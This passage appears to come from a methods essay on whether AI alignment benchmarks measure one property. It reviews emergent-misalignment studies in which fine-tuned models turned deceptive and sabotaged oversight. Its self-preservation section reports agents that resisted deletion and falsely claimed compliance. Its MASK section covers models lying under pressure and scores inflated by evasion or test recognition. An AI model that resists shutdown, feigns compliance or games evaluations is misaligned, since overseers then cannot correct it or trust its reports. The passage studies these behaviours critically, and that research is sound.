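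Others have since found similar features in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and changing features in misaligned models returned the models' behavior almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites evidence that models trained separately to misbehave end up with nearly the same change in their internal activity.

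The quick cure for misalignment seems less robust than misalignment itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues could largely cure a misaligned model with about 120 examples of good code or good health advice, which makes misalignment look like a single switch. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick cure depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Misalignment still appeared after narrow training.

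### Whether everything moves in proportion

If the measured dispositions are a single property, training that changes it should change behaviours in fixed proportions, not just in the same direction. In the common-factor equation with one latent factor f, training that changes only f changes behaviour j by λ_jΔf and behaviour k by λ_kΔf, where λ_j and λ_k are their loadings. The ratio between the two changes is λ_j/λ_k, whatever the training. So if one kind of bad training increased deception twice as much as sycophancy, every other kind should do the same.

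Experiments on emergent misalignment do not fit this prediction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature related to sarcasm did produce factual errors. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on the 44 questions, yet they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

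Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any question on the subject of the training data. Similar training with good answers caused almost no misalignment. To compare common behaviours with rare ones, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r and r′ are the rates of bad behaviour before and after training. A rise from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5.

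The 104 models also answered the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers correlated at 0.84 with the average increase across the eight behaviours. This rate is therefore a good guide to how much a model has changed overall, which supports the idea that the behaviours share a large common component. But it left 40.5% of the variance in the separate behaviours unexplained. It explained 79% of the variance in hostility towards humans but only 28% in deception. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

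These are the results for four of the original models, averaged over the 13 datasets:

| Model | Average increase | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.105 |

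The same training changed all four models by about the same amount overall, but the relative increases in deception and sycophancy differed between model families. In both Qwen models, deception increased nearly twice as much as sycophancy. In Gemma-3-12B, deception increased five times as much as sycophancy, and in Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy hardly increased at all.

Some of this unevenness may come from the measurements. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and a second run could give a somewhat different profile. They also scored only coherent answers, which may be unrepresentative because many models became less coherent. But much of the unevenness is probably systematic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before harmful training to predict how badly it would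 answer them afterward.

In another result from OpenAI's study, scores on two tests did not fall in proportion. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one of which had already had the beneficial-trait training. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts (0.31 with the earlier training and 0.35 without it). On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by only 0.08 with the earlier training but by 0.36 without it. If both tests measured one property, similar declines on the first should have meant similar declines on the second. The model without the earlier training had not had any reinforcement learning, so the smaller decline may be due to reinforcement learning in general and not to the beneficial traits.

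### What a shared cause would leave open

These experiments provide good evidence that some causes affect many dispositions at once, but this doesn't make the dispositions one property. Alcohol impairs memory, balance and judgement together, yet a sober person can be good at one and bad at another. Similarly, a toxic persona feature might affect both deception and sycophancy when researchers strengthen it, but explain little of why one company's ordinary models are more sycophantic than another's. To find out, researchers would need to measure comparable features in many ordinary models and check whether they predict differences in behaviour.

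Most of the experiments also change several things at once. Rewarding a model for beneficial behaviour in health conversations, for example, may teach it honesty, caution and concern for the user, and each of these could carry over to different evaluations. The result would look much like a change in one general disposition.

A cleaner test would train several copies of one model for each disposition, each copy on that disposition alone, and then measure all the dispositions in every copy, along with capability and refusals of harmless requests. With ten dispositions, this would give a ten-by-ten table of changes, with a row for each disposition trained and a column for each one measured. If there were only one property, each row would be roughly a multiple of every other row. If training on honesty improved honesty and little else, the better explanation for the correlations between models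 would be that developers train for all the dispositions together. A team that claims to have found a new disposition could run a small version of this test by training for that disposition alone and comparing the changes with those from training a model only to refuse more often.

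## Two claimed properties assessed from start to finish

The tests from the previous sections fit into an eight-step checklist. An assessor can usually complete the first few steps from the published paper alone, but the last two tend to need new data.

| Step | What to do | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its rivals | Write down what scores each explanation predicts | The claim and a rival predict the same scores |
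| 2. List the tests run | Count every comparison that could have supported the claim | The result is not significant after correction |
| 3. Count independent models | Group models by developer and base model, and recalculate the interval | The interval includes values that the claim rules out |
| 4. Estimate reliability | Split the questions and repeat the runs | Models differ no more than repeated runs of one model do |
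| 5. Test redundancy | Predict the new score from existing ones | Existing scores predict all the repeatable variance |
| 6. Adjust for capability | Remove the part of the score that a broad capability measure predicts | Nothing repeatable remains |
| 7. Compare with a differently built measure | Change the scenarios, the format and the judge | Two reliable measures of the property disagree |
| 8. Confirm on later models | Repeat the same analysis on models released since | The pattern disappears or reverses |

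A claim that fails a step because of a wide interval or a noisy score is unproven rather than false, and better data could still support it. More data won't help if existing benchmarks already predict everything repeatable in the score.

### Self-preservation

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 37 behaviours. They suggest that self-preservation "may be orthogonal, or even opposed, to general alignment". They reason that a useful agent has to persist with its goals, and that this persistence may make it resist correction. If they are right, general alignment training won't reduce self-preservation, and developers will need to target it separately.

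"Orthogonal" implies a correlation of zero, whereas "opposed" implies a negative one. It is also possible that accepting shutdown is an ordinary part of alignment and this benchmark measures it badly.

Even the sign of the result is hard to interpret. In Petrova and Burden's scoring example, a user asks whether the model would like its kill switch removed, and a model that supports keeping it scores 5 out of 5. A high score means less self-preservation, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models were slightly more self-preserving. Yet they write that models with high general scores show less self-preservation. If they reversed the scale for this behaviour, their statement is correct, but then the result is what we would expect if resisting shutdown were an ordinary fault like deception, except that the relation is surprisingly weak.

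The evidence is self-preservation's loading of −0.113 on the general component, the lowest of the 37, and its correlation of −0.26 with another behaviour, the lowest of 666. A loading is a correlation with the component, so the same test applies to both. With 24 independent models, the loading has a p-value of about 0.6 and a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.30, and the correlation has a p-value of about 0.2 and an interval from −0.60 to 0.16. These figures are not corrected for having picked out the lowest values. By a rough calculation, a column of random numbers would typically have a correlation of about −0.25 with at least one of the other 36 behaviours.

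If each of the nine developers counted only once, a correlation would have to reach 0.66 to be significant.

The interval for the loading excludes 0.78, the typical loading of the other behaviours, so this score is unusual. Either a separate property or noise would explain that. *Pressure Reveals Character* doesn't give the number of self-preservation scenarios, but its corrigibility category has 103 scenarios for five behaviours, or about 21 each. Suppose models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which is plausible because their averages for the whole category span only 0.80 points. Suppose also that a model's score on one scenario typically differs from its true average by a point. Averaging 21 scenarios then leaves noise of 1/√21, or 0.22 points, and the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.048), or about 0.46. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.45 with general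 alignment would appear as 0.31, at the edge of the interval. Self-preservation could therefore correlate with general alignment almost as strongly as the benchmark's corrigibility score, which has a loading of 0.47. Petrova and Burden have released their scores for individual scenarios, so anyone could calculate these values instead of assuming them.

A full redundancy test is impossible with 36 predictors and 24 models. But one of the 36, "self-preferential bias", is almost the same property. It is defined as avoiding bias towards the model's own continuation. Its loading is +0.50, but it should also have been negative if self-preservation were opposed to alignment. However, most models scored near the maximum on this behaviour, so it is not a precise measure either.

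For the remaining steps, the best data come from other teams. Migliarini and colleagues tested whether 23 models changed their verdict on an upgrade when they were the system being replaced. They ran 18 of the models several times, and the results varied little enough between runs to imply a reliability of about 0.95. The models' self-preservation rates correlate only −0.22 with scores on GPQA Diamond's science questions, so general capability probably explains little of the difference between models. The amount of reasoning matters much more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in 70% of scenarios at its low reasoning setting and 38% at its high one, so two teams that use different settings could measure different rates for the same model.

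Seven models appear in both studies. Their self-preservation rates have a rank correlation of 0.18 with Petrova and Burden's overall alignment scores, so better-aligned models were, if anything, slightly more self-preserving. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest alignment score and the lowest self-preservation rate, raises the correlation to 0.89. The result supports neither side because one model can change it this much.

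The two measures may not capture the same behaviour as a test of agents with tools. In 43% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the log, never took the step it had promised or claimed. A question about a kill switch would miss these cases. Self-preservation may also have more than one cause. When Zhang and colleagues changed the threat from deletion to restriction, the share of episodes in which agents blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. This was the only change that reduced self-preservation justified by the agent's own fate, while four other changes reduced the kind justified by its task. None of these tests covers everything that the term "self-preservation" suggests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the two studies it reviewed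 tested reactions to sudden crises and left out slower strategies, such as hiding capabilities or acquiring resources.

Later models could easily give different results. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one Google model had the highest rate and a newer one had the lowest. An assessor would need to run all three tests and a broad set of other alignment tests on the latest models.

The evidence does not establish that self-preservation is opposed to general alignment, or that the two are separate. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.26 would require about 114 independent models. If the true correlation is zero, about the same number would give an 80% chance of an interval entirely between −0.3 and 0.3, which would be good evidence that the two are separate. That many independent models may not exist, so it would be more practical to train one model to accept shutdown and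 check whether its other behaviours get worse, as they should if the two are opposed.

### Honesty as MASK measures it

Many tests of "honesty" check whether a model's answers are true, which rewards knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying directly by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Several of these researchers also co-wrote *Safetywashing*.

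MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each concerns a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model about the fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
2. In a separate conversation, give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood.
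3. Have a judge model work out which answer each reply gives, then compare the answers by program.

A model that says the rate was below 5% is inaccurate but honest if it believes this, and lying if it believes the true figure. Some replies count as neither honest nor lies, because the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The published honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so these replies raise it as much as honest ones do.

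The claim is that MASK scores reflect a model's willingness to contradict its own beliefs. They could instead reflect how much the model knows, how often it evades questions, or how readily it role-plays.

#### Chance, noise and knowledge

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the negative correlation between honesty and training compute. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.60 across 27 models, compared with +0.87 between accuracy and compute. The p-value for the −0.60 is about 0.001, which would survive correction for a few dozen tests if the models were independent. They are not independent, because 21 of the 32 models in the full results come from Meta and Alibaba, and the rest come from five other developers.

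With so many examples, the choice of questions adds little noise, and the Kuder–Richardson formula gives a reliability of about 0.99. Judge errors are a bigger concern. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automated judge's 86.4% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models could come from the judge. Single answers are also unstable. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples in one run, but it lied at least once in ten runs on 63.0% of them.

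The relation between honesty and accuracy depends on how the score treats replies that are neither honest nor lies. These figures come from the published results for all 32 models:

| Honesty score | Correlation with accuracy | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are not lies (the published score) | −0.70 | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Replies that are explicitly honest | +0.21 | 13.9% | 47.6% |
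| Honest replies as a share of honest replies and lies | −0.54 | 51% | 64% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that was accurate on only 23% of the examples, has the highest published honesty score of the 32 models. It rarely lied or answered honestly, because on most examples it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. To address this problem, Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation with compute was still negative but weaker, and it disappeared when they counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs.

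MASK still measures something other than accuracy. Among the 13 models with accuracy above 70%, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. MASK therefore separates lying from inaccuracy in a single answer, but its published score for a whole model still depends on the model's knowledge. Petrova and Burden cite MASK as evidence that honesty does not correlate with general capability, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.60 between honesty and compute.

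#### Lying or playing a part

A redundancy test for MASK should include benchmarks of refusal and instruction following, because many of its prompts assign the model a role with a reason to deceive. A model that follows these instructions closely will lie more often, and a model that refuses them will score higher on honesty.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model playing a part may not intend to deceive anyone. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but wrote the reply as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK would count this as a lie, even though an actor who says the same line on stage is not lying.

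Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind also asked four Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's prompts in real use. The newer and larger models mostly found them implausible. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of a prompt's writer, it often guessed AI safety researcher. Asking about realism may itself lead a model to call a prompt unrealistic, so these answers don't prove that models recognize the prompts as artificial during the test. Ren and colleagues had also tried to exclude obvious fiction. But the objection is serious because their definition of lying requires an intention to be believed, and they build this intention into the scenarios without checking whether the model has it.

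Smith and colleagues also warn that a prompt can change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, and it would be a mistake to call that a lie. On MASK's prompts, however, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always made it give its real identity, so role-play is probably a bigger problem for this benchmark than changed beliefs.

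#### Other measures and later models

Ren and colleagues compared MASK with two other signs of honesty. They asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its previous statement had been true, and its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This shows that the model could tell its statement was false, but an actor could also tell that a scripted line was false. The other comparison is more independent. The researchers used each model's choices between outcomes to infer how much it valued honest ones, such as returning a lost wallet. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less on MASK (correlation −0.52). That is moderate agreement between two very different methods, although both rely on what models say in invented situations.

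*Lies We Can See* (2026) compares MASK scores for 12 newer models with how often each won a game as a hidden impostor. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had high honesty scores but about average success as impostors, and the paper does not claim that MASK predicts success in the game. These results are weak evidence against MASK, because the game measures the capability to deceive when a role requires it, and a model that can deceive well may still rarely lie.

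Training and other interventions change MASK scores. Jagadeesh and colleagues improved OpenAI's model on MASK by rewarding beneficial traits, but this also made the model refuse more often. They left MASK out of their matrix of 33 evaluations, so their correlations can't show whether it duplicates another test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that shifting Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. In the original MASK results for this model, 55.1% of replies were not lies, but only 24.7% were explicitly honest. The 53.6% is close to the first figure, so the score probably counts evasions as honest, and some of the improvement may be evasion.

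Later models still differ widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for CWM, a coding model. It describes the score as the proportion of honest responses, which would differ from the published MASK score under the original definitions. If gpt-oss-120b was explicitly honest 88.3% of the time, it far exceeded the original record of 47.6%, but if the figure includes evasions, the improvement could be much smaller. Neither this report nor the game study establishes whether more capable models still lie more.

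MASK passes the tests for chance and reliability, and it measures something other than accuracy. Its published score is not independent of knowledge, so it should not be used to compare small models with large ones. It agrees moderately with other measures, and its relation with capability still needs to be confirmed on later models. The label "honesty" is too broad because it also implies an intention that the test doesn't establish. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The distinction matters because, as Smith and colleagues note, xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework. A developer could improve the score by making a model evade more questions or recognise more tests, and neither would make it more honest with users.

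### What a paper should publish

Both assessments stalled on details that would have taken a few lines to report, such as the direction of a scale or the treatment of evasions. To let others repeat an assessment, a paper should publish at least:

- the claim, its rivals and the thresholds for success, written before the analysis, with any later changes
- every test run, including abandoned prompts, metrics, judges and selections of models
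- each model's exact version, reasoning setting, developer, release date and, where known, base model
- the score for every model on every question, from at least two runs, with evasions and refusals kept separate
- the number of questions behind each score, and whether a high score is good or bad
- the prompts, scoring rules and judge, with the human labels used to check the judge
- the capability scores used for adjustment
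- the code and a fixed copy of the data.

Zhu's study of economic benchmarks comes close to this standard. Zhu chose the rule for including models and benchmarks before looking at any scores, and reported two failed tests as failures. The paper also gives a cryptographic hash of the leaderboard data, a short code that changes if any figure is altered. The released software checks that its output matches the published results. Others who get a different result can therefore tell whether it comes from different data or a different method.

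Publishing every question would let developers train on them. A team can instead keep some questions private, as Ren and colleagues did, but release every model's result on each private question under a code number. Outsiders could then calculate reliability and correlations without seeing the questions.
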